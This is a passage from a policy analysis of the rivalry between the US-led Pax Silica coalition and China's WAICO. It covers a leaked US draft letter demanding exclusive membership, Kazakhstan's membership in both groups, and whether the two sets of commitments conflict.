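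Macron objected to Washington treating allies like rivals, not to controls as such. Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026) quotes him calling it "a good thing" that American officials saw the danger of frontier models, but describing their reaction as "in some regards strictly nationalist". In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he said he wanted to keep such models away from authoritarian regimes, but that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". His objection does not imply that he wanted to join a Chinese organisation.

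Macron may also have been bargaining. The G7 leaders were discussing a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, and he expected progress within weeks. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had told Fortune (2026) a day earlier that Macron was playing China off against the United States to create leverage. Threats not to buy are normal in negotiations, so this one is weak evidence of what French companies and ministries would do.

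### Exclusivity without a guarantee

A buyer who promises to use only one supplier usually wants guaranteed delivery in return, because the promise takes away the buyer's fallback. Suppose a tax office checks for fraud with an American model over the internet. If Washington cuts off access, the checks stop unless the office also keeps a weaker model on its own machines, which would continue them with more mistakes. The quoted lines of the draft letter include a request for commitment but no guarantee of access.

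Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations and a former US trade representative, makes the fullest version of this argument. His *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares American control of frontier models to China's control of magnets and Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz. The comparison is awkward for Helberg, whose case for Pax Silica was partly a complaint about such coercion.

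Froman thought foreigners now had to choose between American models they could lose access to at any time and domestic or open-source ones. The open-source models came largely from China, were a step behind the best and carried risks of their own. He expected some countries might still choose "AI sovereignty over serfdom". The result could be a more divided AI market and slower growth, and Washington would find it harder to define the world's AI systems.

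Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, made a narrower forecast in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). He thought much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models "at least on the margin".

In late June Omran Sharaf, who is responsible for science and technology at the Emirati foreign ministry, told Axios it was "too early to tell" how decisions like the Anthropic order would affect his country's pursuit of "strategic autonomy" with trusted partners. By 2 July he was asking for such partners to be "included in the process" of controlling the technology, so that all would apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". A government with a say in when Washington cuts off access has less reason to fear relying on American models.

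On 13 July, Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reported that the UAE's government and approved companies no longer needed licences to buy advanced American chips. Abu Dhabi had lobbied for this for years, so the change was hardly a reply to Sharaf. It was not a standard benefit of Pax Silica either, since Israel, a founding member, did not get the same status. But it reduced the UAE's exposure, because a country with its own chips can run open-weight models whatever happens to Anthropic's.

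In the Axios article that carried Sharaf's July remarks, A. J. Bhadelia, head of government affairs at Cohere, described how governments were adapting. "We'll be part of Pax Silica, yes", he said. Governments would work with American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't". Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models, gains when governments look beyond American suppliers, so Bhadelia is not neutral. Still, the EU behaved much as he described. It signed on to Pax Silica the week after the Evian summit, although Regnier had called the Anthropic episode further proof that Europe needed technological sovereignty.

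A government that distrusts Washington can still join a non-binding coalition, because joining requires little of it. The critics argue that such a government would refuse exclusivity, which requires more.

One problem with this argument is that partners may have nowhere else to go. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called Chinese models an attractive back-up for some uses, but he thought no other country was close enough in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider. Clemens Fuest, who leads Germany's ifo Institute, said the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI infrastructure, China 15 percent and Europe less than 5 percent, DW reported. Governments that depend on Washington this heavily might accept its condition even if they resent it.

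The other problem is that the letter is about memberships. The quoted lines don't stop a Pax Silica member from running a Chinese open-weight model or paying for a French one, so a government could follow Carney's and Macron's advice without joining WAICO. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise recommends that middle powers keep a choice between the United States and China without cutting valuable ties or trying to make everything themselves. A critic could reply that a government which expects to need Chinese models in an emergency also wants good relations with Beijing, and that Washington might object to the software next. This reply is plausible, but it makes the argument more speculative than the complaint about the switch.

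### China's claim to be the open alternative

Rui Ma, a China analyst, responded to the letter on X within hours of the Reuters report. According to The Next Web's summary, she thought the letter might do the United States more harm than good, because the world could see one side using supply chains and controlled access as weapons while the other promoted open technology and broad access. She also warned that alliances are not permanent and incentives change.

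"Open" has two meanings here. Many Chinese models are open to download, and WAICO is open to any country that wants to join, which Stanciuc calls "the whole pitch". The June order made American technology look less open, and the letter would make the American coalition look less open too. Kazakhstan did not have to leave Pax Silica to join WAICO, so Beijing could look more generous without offering anything new.

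The political scientist Bremmer made a related point on 17 August in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026). He called Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" and doubted only the wisdom of tying it to a choice between the two powers. He said that many governments already worried about depending on the United States and that Trump's policies "might not have staying power".

Excluding countries from Pax Silica could also help China commercially. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official who now works at the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, warned in June of a "Huawei model on steroids". China can supply models together with the infrastructure to run them, at little or no cost, and a country that builds on that equipment may find it incompatible with American systems. If Washington pushes such a country out of Pax Silica, it loses one way to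 offer an alternative. Weinstein gave her warning before the letter and was discussing Chinese exports, so applying it to exclusion from Pax Silica is an inference.

The argument applies most in Southeast Asia, where many governments had not committed to either side. Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar in Singapore, said in NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026) that both powers had long put pressure on the region but had become "much more prepared" to do so in public. Wong, Babic and Ilovski still thought in September that the region could keep ties with both (*ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, 2026). The photograph above their article shows a march against Pax Silica in Manila on 13 August, so the coalition already had opponents there before the letter became public the next day.

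However, if Beijing goes ahead with its own limits on foreign access, a government that had turned to China because Washington could cut off its access to AI might find that Beijing could do the same. It would keep any models it had already downloaded, but they would gradually fall behind newer ones.

### Washington's own dialogue

No prominent critic seems to have set out the third argument in full. Bremmer came closest, because he doubted that AI was a zero-sum technology and thought that managing its risks would take more global coordination. Bessent had himself agreed to seek some coordination with China. A government that wanted to join WAICO could say that it was worried about the same risks and also wanted to discuss them with China.

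One reply is that talking to a rival is different from joining its organisation, but large countries can act on that distinction more easily than small ones. The United States is powerful enough to get a meeting about AI with Chinese ministers, whereas a country like Laos, one of WAICO's founders, has more need of an organisation to make itself heard. That argument for joining is weaker for Singapore, whose prime minister can raise AI with Chinese leaders without joining anything.

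Chatham House's *Trump's treatment of US allies has weakened his negotiating position with Xi* (2026), published in May before both the Anthropic order and the letter, welcomed the Pax Silica coalition as a sign that the administration was learning that acting alone could reduce American power. If that is right, willing partners give Bessent more leverage in the talks, and he would lose some of it if the letter alienated them.

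### What each argument predicts

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Partners will not give exclusivity to a supplier that may cut them off | Governments sign non-binding American texts but refuse to rule out WAICO, and they add other suppliers. They yield more readily where Washington guarantees access. | Governments rule out WAICO without getting a guarantee, or go on relying on American models as before |
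| A demand to choose lends weight to China's claim to openness | After 14 August, undecided governments move towards WAICO or give American pressure as a reason to avoid Pax Silica | Governments with invitations turn WAICO down, while Pax Silica keeps growing |
| Washington's dialogue with Beijing weakens its objection to other countries' contacts | Governments cite the American talks when they defend dealings with WAICO, and American officials press the demand less while talks continue | Governments accept that talks and membership differ, and American officials press both policies without losing partners |

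Some evidence that looks relevant is a weak test of Khan's forecast. The EU announced its plan for technological sovereignty in early June, before the Anthropic order, so spending under that plan is not a reaction to the order. Use of Chinese models is also hard to interpret. The head of Hugging Face, which distributes open models, said in August that China had 41 percent of downloads, but people also choose Chinese models because they are cheap and improving. A larger shift among foreign customers than among American ones would be better evidence for the forecast, since only the foreigners had reason to fear a ban based on nationality.

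The State Department may never have sent the letter, which also weakens the second and third arguments. Governments that read about it in the press could keep their options open without refusing a formal request. Their behaviour since August is therefore reasonable evidence of whether the publicity scared them, but weak evidence of how they would respond if Washington required an answer.

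## Kazakhstan and the case for belonging to both coalitions

Kazakhstan already belonged to both coalitions, so it could not respond to the leaked letter by putting off a decision about WAICO. It is still the only country known to belong to both. It is the best available test of the letter, but it is not a typical partner because it borders both China and Russia, makes no advanced chips, and supplies more than a quarter of the uranium delivered to American power reactors.

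### Two accessions in three weeks

Kazakhstan became the coalition's first Central Asian member on 25 June, when its AI minister, Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026).

Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev addressed the AI conference in Shanghai the next day. In *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Assel Bitabar writes that Tokayev stood at Xi's right for the group photograph, opened his speech in Mandarin and spoke second, ahead of the UN secretary-general. Governments settle such details in advance, Bitabar notes, so Beijing evidently wanted to show Tokayev off.

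In return, Tokayev told the audience that Kazakhs regarded Xi as "a great leader of historic scale" and called the creation of WAICO "a decision of historic significance", according to the presidential office's account, Akorda's *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). He also offered to host the organisation's first meeting and its Central Asian office, and proposed an international network of AI schools under its auspices. These offers are stronger evidence of commitment than the praise, because a government that wanted only nominal membership would not have made them.

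Tokayev had already endorsed the Chinese plan when Kazakhstan joined the American coalition. In 2025 he said that Kazakhstan should support the plan "and take part in preparatory activities", as Xinhua Silk Road reported. Kazakhstan's later signature with China is therefore not evidence that it drifted towards China after joining the American coalition. Helberg had also said in January that good relations with China need not keep Kazakhstan out of the coalition.

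Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant who follows Central Asia, told Radio Free Europe's Russian-language service for the region that he did not think joining both coalitions was a mistake. But he thought Astana had miscalculated by not expecting Washington to draw a "red line" (Азаттык Азия, *Pax Silica или WAICO*, 2026). The miscalculation is understandable, since Washington had drawn no such line in public when Kazakhstan signed.

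### What each side wants

Washington is interested mainly in Kazakhstan's minerals and energy. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), the country mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025, and its uranium made up 28 percent of deliveries to American civilian reactor operators, second only to Canada's. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant turns uranium into reactor fuel and also processes the rarer metals niobium, tantalum and beryllium. Other Kazakh metals, such as zinc, aluminium and copper, go into power and communications equipment.

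Uranium matters to AI only because data centres need a great deal of electricity. Gallium is closer to the coalition's original purpose, because some specialised chips contain it and China refines nearly all of the world's supply. Eurasian Resources Group, a mining company, has a long-term supply agreement with Mitsubishi and plans to produce 15 tonnes a year in Kazakhstan, a small amount compared with the several hundred tonnes China produces. A tungsten project with American support is also still in preparation, so much of what Kazakhstan could add to the chip supply chain is not yet available.

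Beijing's aims are less well documented. Chinese companies gain a customer for their equipment, and WAICO gained the only one of its 29 founders that was already an American partner.

Kazakhstan wants to stop depending on raw materials. Oil makes up about half of its exports, according to Bitabar. Madiyev said in June that the country aimed to process its own critical minerals, make high-tech goods, build data centres and train engineers. Alimzhanov (2026), in *Kazakhstan's Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment*, called the accession "an investment signal", and the government probably saw it that way too.

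Both powers already help with most of this. The table also draws on Alekeyev's opinion article *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026), and The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026).

| | From the American side | From the Chinese side | Sources |
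|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Nvidia H200 chips for both national supercomputers | Projects with Huawei | RUSI; The Times of Central Asia |
| Language models | Weights published by Meta, the basis of the Kazakh models KazLLM and Sherkala | A partnership with the company 01.AI on the national model AlemLLM | RUSI; Alekeyev |
| Investment | A planned $10 billion for data centres at Ekibastuz | More than 70 commercial agreements with a stated value above $15 billion, some of them for Ekibastuz | RUSI; The Times of Central Asia |
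| Training | Possible joint programmes with leading universities | Courses in China for Kazakh space engineers; exchanges of researchers | Government of Kazakhstan; Eurasianet |

Few of these benefits depend on membership of either coalition. In 2024, a year before Pax Silica existed, Kazakhstan was already waiting for an American licence for its first supercomputer. The investment totals are promises, and companies often spend less than they promise.

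Kazakhstan has signed agreements with American and Chinese companies for the same development in Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. In June the AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer that works with Nvidia. Madiyev says the site will run 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. The agreements with Chinese companies followed in July. It is unclear whether the Chinese projects would share buildings, power supplies or networks with Firebird's.

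### The Kazakh argument

Kazakh officials have not answered the letter in public or set out a full defence of belonging to both coalitions. Their argument has to be inferred from their statements about each coalition and from the country's usual foreign policy.

Kazakhstan calls this policy "multi-vector". Haidar (2026) explains in *Experts* that this means working with Russia, China, the United States, the European Union and others without depending on any one of them. The historian Kukeyeva argues in *From Balancing to Active Hedging* that the war in Ukraine pushed Kazakhstan further in 2022. It now deliberately reduces its exposure to each power and uses its seats in international forums to win economic and political benefits. In *Kazakhstan*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Kassenova (2026) calls the country a "lightweight" by conventional measures but sees its location as an asset,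 because it connects and separates larger powers.

Tokayev's case for applying this policy to AI starts from inequality. According to Akorda, he has warned that AI "inherently tends to concentrate capital and technology in the hands of global leaders", and that the gap will become permanent without timely action. In Shanghai he said, "No country should remain only a consumer of Artificial Intelligence". If that is right, a country without its own chips or frontier models should accept technology from anyone who offers it and try to be present wherever governments write the rules.

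He went further in an interview with Xinhua around the start of September, saying that AI should not become "the privilege of a narrow circle" of advanced states or "a new instrument of geopolitical confrontation and pressure". He added that Kazakhstan's approach was in line with China's. The Times of Central Asia cautions that nobody has established a link between these remarks and the letter.

Madiyev's emphasis had been different in Washington, where he called Kazakhstan "a reliable technology node". The two men did not contradict each other, but each said what his hosts wanted to hear. An American official who read both statements might reasonably wonder what Madiyev meant by "reliable".

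Hedging protects a country best where one supplier can replace another. Kazakhstan is fairly well protected on language models, because it can keep the Meta weights it has already downloaded, and its developers could build on one power's models if the other stopped publishing new ones. Chips are harder to replace, because a data centre designed for Nvidia processors would need new hardware and much rewritten software to switch to Huawei's. Belonging to both coalitions therefore protects Kazakhstan better against losing access to a model than against losing an export licence for chips.

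Some analysts quoted by Азаттык Азия see a natural division of labour: Kazakhstan works with the United States on infrastructure, semiconductors and minerals, and with China on regulation, training and AI development. This would make double membership easier to defend, but it doesn't match the agreements Kazakhstan has signed. Huawei sells infrastructure, and the Chinese deals at Ekibastuz are for data centres.

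### Beijing's argument, and who else makes it

The Chinese government says countries do not need to choose sides. Its embassy in Washington responded to the letter by urging the United States to stop pressing them to do so. WAICO is open to any state. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the proposed organisation an "international public good", according to Xinhua Silk Road. The day after the founding, his colleague Lin Jian said China would work with other countries through "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", Haidar reported.

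In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Published model weights come close to this, because a ministry in Astana that downloads a Chinese model leaves no less for one in Jakarta, and Beijing cannot recall the file. Chips, data centres and places on training courses do not fit the definition, because supplies are limited and someone decides who gets them. China's most advanced models may soon stop fitting it too, if Beijing adopts the limits on foreign access it has been considering.

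Beijing also loses very little by being open. WAICO is new and needs members, and every American partner that joins makes it look less like a Chinese bloc. That openness would be harder to maintain if a WAICO member wanted to give an American coalition control over something China needed. Kazakhstan comes closest, since it has promised minerals to a group that wants to depend less on China. Beijing has not objected publicly, but the quantities are still small.

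Uzbekistan has made the plainest official case for working with both powers. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to President Shavkat Mirziyoyev, told a technology forum in Tashkent on 24 August that American companies had the best chips and models while China offered much cheaper open-source ones. "And we would like to have access to both", Eurasianet quoted him as saying. But Khodjaev was defending a choice of suppliers, and Uzbekistan belongs only to WAICO. Singapore has said much the same about technology without joining the Chinese organisation. Only Kazakhstan's government seems able to defend membership of both coalitions from experience, and it has avoided the subject.

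The idea has more advocates outside government. Two weeks before the letter leaked, Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argued in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* that power in AI comes from managing dependencies that range from minerals to legal norms, and that states would not pick a side.

### Why a mineral supplier might worry Washington

Pax Silica exists partly so that its members do not have to rely on countries that might cut off supplies under pressure. If Kazakhstan became an important source of gallium or tungsten and Beijing could persuade it to withhold them, the coalition would have replaced one unreliable supplier with another.

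This is a serious worry, but leaving WAICO would do little to remove it, because Beijing's influence over Kazakhstan comes from a shared border and extensive trade. China supplies 32.2 percent of the country's imports and Russia 27 percent, according to Atlas Institute's *A Message to Europe*, which cites national statistics from 2025. Expelling Kazakhstan from Pax Silica could make the problem worse, since new mines and refineries need years of foreign investment, and China would be an obvious alternative source.

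The worry about technology is better founded. The Times of Central Asia argues that WAICO membership matters more for projects involving advanced technology, data or digital infrastructure than for ordinary mining. Ekibastuz is the obvious example, because it may bring some of Nvidia's best chips to a development that also has Chinese partners. Kazakhstan has tightened its controls on goods with both civilian and military uses and tracks them electronically, which should help. But American officials would probably want their own checks, and they could write these into the chip licences whether or not Kazakhstan stayed in WAICO.

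American officials may also worry that if Kazakhstan keeps both memberships without penalty, Singapore or another partner with more sensitive technology could ask for the same treatment. This concern explains better than Washington's other possible reasons why officials would draft a general rule instead of settling the matter quietly with Astana.

### Kazakhstan's conduct since August

Kazakhstan kept working with China after the letter leaked. On 18 August the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for analysing scientific literature and planning experiments. They are also developing models for managing water in a project called DeepBas. On 1 September Tokayev proposed a network of AI centres within the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China and Russia (Interfax-Kazakhstan, *Tokayev proposes SCO network of AI centers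 with universities, tech firms*, 2026).

Paul Kapur, the assistant secretary of state for South and Central Asia, visited Astana in late August and expressed concern about Kazakhstan's part in two "mutually exclusive" initiatives, according to the news site Cronos.Asia, as cited by Азаттык Азия. The account is second-hand and does not include the Kazakh reply. If it is accurate, Washington made the letter's main point in person without sending the letter, and may have gone further, since the draft's published wording leaves room to argue that the two initiatives do not conflict.

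By 10 September Kazakhstan had not announced that it was reconsidering Pax Silica, and it courted the American side as well that autumn. On 2 October Kazakhtelecom and a partner signed an initial agreement with Firebird's local company to build a data centre. The same day, Tokayev made a proposal about the Washington Model, a set of voluntary safety rules that six American technology companies had signed at the White House on 29 September. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, visited an AI centre in Astana on 23 October, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *NVIDIA Founder and CEO Visits Astana for the First Time* (2026).

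On 6 November Tokayev and King Abdullah II of Jordan hosted a meeting in Kazakhstan on AI security, part of a Jordanian security initiative called the Aqaba Process. Alekeyev reads the meeting as an attempt to turn dependence on foreign technology into influence by giving others a place to discuss the rules. On 9 November he wrote that Kazakhstan was still a member of both coalitions and had still said nothing about the letter.

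Publicity, and perhaps a private warning, did not change Kazakhstan's position in three months. This is weaker evidence that the country would defy a formal demand with a deadline, because it does not seem to have received one. The record also does not show that the June ban pushed Kazakhstan towards China, since Tokayev had backed the Chinese organisation the year before.

### Who has leverage

Washington's strongest influence over Kazakhstan comes from the supply of chips. Kazakhstan had to delay its first supercomputer while it waited for an American licence, and it needs far more processors for its plans at Ekibastuz. Madiyev hopes to open the first 186 megawatts of capacity there in 2027, so the government has a strong reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington before then.

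The Commerce Department controls the licences, however, and refusing them would also hurt Firebird and Nvidia. It might also lead Kazakhstan to fill the site with Huawei equipment. Exclusion from Pax Silica, the State Department's own threat, would not by itself cancel a licence, a uranium contract or a data centre.

Beijing's influence is broader and harder to avoid. China is next door, and Kazakhstan could delay a data centre more easily than it could replace the third of its imports that come from China. Sánchez doubted that Astana would choose Washington over Beijing on certain questions and thought American pressure could easily backfire. In The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026), the Kazakh political scientist Zamir Karazhanov also expected pressure to fail. He thought Kazakhstan was probably closer to the Chinese approach for now,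 but acknowledged that the country depends on foreign partners for advanced hardware.

Russia could complicate a decision to leave WAICO, which it helped found. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has called Pax Silica an attempt to entrench American dominance and stop countries going over to China, according to the Russian magazine Profile. In September he said only that Moscow was watching the coalition's work.

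Kazakhstan has some leverage. American reactor operators would struggle to quickly replace the 28 percent of their uranium that comes from Kazakhstan, and Washington has few other partners in Central Asia with as much to offer. Kazakhstan could hardly stop selling uranium without hurting itself, but it could favour Chinese investors when it awards new mining projects. Both governments therefore have a reason to settle for something short of expulsion, such as strict safeguards at Ekibastuz and continued cooperation on minerals.

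## Do the two memberships conflict?

The State Department's draft letter would rule out a second membership only if the other initiative duplicates Pax Silica and has expectations that conflict with Washington's. WAICO partly meets the first condition, because both groups arrange training, joint research and business deals in AI. It hardly meets the second, because a government could do nearly everything the American texts call for and still take part in WAICO's work. But that government would have some trouble over technical standards and the choice of suppliers, and it would have to keep controlled American technology out of joint projects with China.

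### What WAICO's members signed

WAICO has a more formal structure than Pax Silica. It has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC's summary of the founding agreement. SESEC is a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards. Any state can join WAICO, and the Council can give observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation. It can also set up working groups. When SESEC wrote, WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance.

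Observer status might suit a government that Washington has warned against WAICO membership. Observers usually attend meetings without voting or taking on a member's duties. As an observer, Singapore could follow WAICO's work without being a member, and the quoted lines of the letter are about membership.

The organisation's aims are broad. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists international cooperation and global governance on AI, in line with the UN Charter, so that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". SESEC describes three priorities for the actual work:

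1. Help developing countries build their own expertise in AI, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy.
2. Run a platform that matches countries that need AI with suppliers, and encourage them to build open-source technology together.
3. Support the United Nations, partly by helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

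RCC is a telecommunications body for former Soviet states, six of which helped found WAICO. It gives a more technical list of functions, which includes harmonising technical standards and making sure that different countries' AI products work together.

None of these accounts mentions a rule against joining other groups. The agreement could still contain one, but that is very unlikely, because Beijing has accepted Kazakhstan and invited Singapore, which both already belong to Pax Silica.

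The same accounts omit how a member can withdraw, how the Council votes and when the agreement takes effect. Treaties that create organisations usually take effect only after a set number of governments ratify them, so the signatories may not yet have legal duties to WAICO.

The voting rule could matter more in the long run. If a majority on the Council can bind all members, a country might have to adopt a standard it voted against. If the Council works by consensus or only makes recommendations, membership commits a government to little beyond attending meetings and perhaps paying a fee.

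### What Pax Silica's signatories promised

Pax Silica's members describe it differently. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) presents the declaration as an agreement about technology supply chains. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives AI and supply chain security equal weight. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in March that the State Department had always meant the coalition to be more about AI than semiconductors.

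Carnegie's reading weakens one defence of double membership, that Pax Silica deals with factories and WAICO with AI. The *Pax Silica Declaration* supports Carnegie's reading, because it lists software and "frontier foundation models" as areas for partnership, along with chips, minerals, energy and transport.

The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" in their supply chains and find reliable suppliers that follow fair market practices. They also want to build "trusted information networks", which include fibre-optic cables and data centres. They plan to work together on "investment security practices", which usually means checking who is buying a sensitive company or piece of infrastructure. They also intend to coordinate against overcapacity and dumping, the sale of goods abroad at unfairly low prices.

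The words "export controls" do not appear in the Declaration, and it does not commit members to copying American controls. Washington could still cite the passage on protecting sensitive technologies when asking a member to help stop smugglers from moving American chips through its ports.

The AI Opportunity Statement is about growth. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories favour rules that make AI easier to test and deploy, and plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips. They want more cross-border venture capital and more investment in data centres. They will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", meaning the chips, networks, models and applications that a customer needs to use AI.

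Ten members went further on 15 November, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026), they intend to prevent unauthorised transfers of sensitive knowledge and to depend less on outside suppliers. They will cooperate on hardware, software, energy, communications, logistics and data. These promises are the hardest to combine with WAICO membership, but Kazakhstan did not make them.

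### What each group offers

At the June summit, Helberg told the Indian news agency IANS that Pax Silica was meant to be a "two-way street" and that he wanted "tangible projects". IANS's *AI security* (2026) lists his examples. Panama would receive $50 million in American aid for Pax Pass, the logistics platform for AI goods. Stanford University would help develop an advanced manufacturing curriculum called the Foundry School. The Philippines would host an economic security zone, a large industrial site for AI and manufacturing.

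These projects are at an early stage. On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still treated it as an open question how Washington would finance and monitor the Panama project and a proposed $250 million fund.

The Philippine zone also involved a dispute over sovereignty. In May Joshua Bingcang, the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site, said the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. He said the Philippine government had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said Washington wanted legal certainty for investors. Whichever account is right, the hard bargaining was over a project separate from the Declaration, which contains no terms this specific.

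China has pledged 5,000 training places, which fits WAICO's first priority. A government with few AI engineers may find this more useful than an investment network that mainly suits countries with factories, ports or minerals. Bean would like Washington to compete by extending the Foundry School to poorer countries that want training in programming and engineering.

Both groups would then train people from some of the same countries. This is duplication in the letter's sense, but it does no obvious harm, since a Kazakh engineer can take a course in Shanghai one year and study the Stanford curriculum the next.

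### Comparing the promises

| Matter | WAICO | Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals, energy and chip production | Not among its three priorities | Central to both texts | No |
| Training and research | Courses, joint research, exchanges on policy | A manufacturing curriculum; research on energy, minerals and chips | No, but they overlap |
| Open-source AI | Countries build it together | Signatories support open and closed models | No |
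| Regulation | Reduce risks and promote safe, ethical AI | Light rules that favour growth | Not unless WAICO adopts strict binding rules |
| The United Nations | Support its role in AI | No mention | No |
| Technical standards | Harmonise them | No mention | Some friction |
| Suppliers | Match buyers with sellers | Prefer trusted vendors and networks | Some friction |
| Unfair trade | Not among its three priorities | Coordinate against dumping and overcapacity | Some friction if the measures hit Chinese AI products |
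| Sensitive technology | Cooperate on technology with all members | Protect it from "undue access, influence, or control" | Yes, if a member shares controlled technology |

The texts in the row on regulation are compatible, although they seem to set caution against speed. A government can let companies release AI products without a licence and still send its officials to Shanghai to learn how to test them. On the United Nations, Kratsios was speaking for the White House when he rejected global governance of AI, and the Pax Silica signatories did not promise to reject it too.

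Governments already combine memberships of this kind. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a forum that grew out of the G7 and that the United States helped found in 2020, before they helped found WAICO. SESEC calls WAICO a developing-country counterpart to that forum. Several Pax Silica members, including Britain, Germany and Australia, also belong to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up in Beijing a decade ago despite American misgivings.

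An American official could answer that, unlike a development bank, which lends money, an AI organisation may shape which technology its members use. This point is fair and applies mainly to standards and suppliers.

### Standards and suppliers

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as labelling an AI-generated picture or testing a medical model for errors. Standards affect trade because governments often write them into contracts. Suppose WAICO recommends a test that Chinese companies designed, and Kazakhstan's health ministry then requires it for software that reads X-rays. A Chinese supplier has already passed the test, while an American one has to spend time and money adapting its product or give up the contract.

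SESEC considers it unclear whether WAICO's open structure will produce real pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese-led standards. Most members have limited technical capabilities, so they may find it hard to propose alternatives or even to judge what China proposes.

But harmonisation would not necessarily favour China. WAICO could adopt specifications from international bodies in which American companies also take part. A product can often meet two standards, so a government in both coalitions could ask for test results in either format. This would take its officials some effort but would not break any promise in the American texts, which do not mention standards.

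The two memberships conflict more over the choice of suppliers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Pax Silica appears to be the front end of an effort to promote American technology. WAICO's matching platform is likely to promote Chinese technology in much the same way, since few of its other members sell advanced AI abroad.

If Kazakhstan wanted a new data centre, WAICO's platform might put it in touch with Huawei. Washington would object that Huawei does not belong in a "trusted" network. Kazakhstan could reply that the Declaration does not define "trusted", and that the signatories only "seek to build" such networks and do not promise to remove other equipment. Washington would probably still object, and might delay an investment or a chip licence. But it would object in the same way if Kazakhstan had met Huawei at a trade fair instead of through WAICO.

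Leaving WAICO therefore would not settle a dispute over suppliers. Conditions on a particular project would do more to settle it. For instance, Washington might require an American-backed data centre to use no Chinese network equipment, without restricting what the rest of the country buys.

### Shared technology and the principle of openness

The two memberships would conflict most clearly if a country in both groups shared controlled technology. Suppose Kazakhstan offered a WAICO research project computing time on one of its Nvidia supercomputers, and Chinese engineers used it to train a model they could not easily train at home. That could breach the conditions of an American licence, and it would be hard to reconcile with the Declaration's passage on "undue access".

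Kazakhstan would commit the breach by offering computing time. It could belong to WAICO for years without making such an offer, or make one to a Chinese university without belonging. It could also take part in a safer version of the same project by sharing public weather data or running the work on a machine without controlled chips. Washington would need to know which of these was happening, and could not learn that from a list of memberships.

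Monitoring could address the danger that a Pax Silica member lets a Chinese customer use its chips, whether or not that member also belongs to WAICO. In February, before the United Arab Emirates proposed its chip-tracking platform to the coalition, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 announced a similar system. Middle East AI News reports that it would track chips continuously with cryptography instead of relying on occasional audits, and that G42 offered it as a model for other Pax Silica countries. G42 wants American chips, so it has reason to make the system sound reassuring, but the system would still address this danger.

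The two memberships also conflict in principle. WAICO aims for an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI, according to SESEC's summary, while Pax Silica depends on discriminating between trusted partners and everyone else. SESEC traces WAICO back to China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, described the San Francisco agreement as this kind of group, an "exclusive small circle".

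If WAICO's members had to apply the non-discrimination principle strictly, none of them could join Pax Silica. Beijing does not seem to read it that way, or it would have objected to Kazakhstan. The principle is also general enough to leave a lot of room for interpretation. Beijing may itself limit foreign access to Chinese models, which would be awkward if WAICO took non-discrimination literally.

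Tanner and colleagues conclude that China wants to build an alternative institutional structure for governing AI, and Washington does not want it to succeed. A country that joins WAICO helps China a little by adding to the organisation's membership. The American official who spoke to Reuters seems to have had this political objection in mind, and it is a reasonable one. But the members of Pax Silica did not promise to oppose China's plans for AI governance, and some might not have signed the Declaration if it had asked them to.

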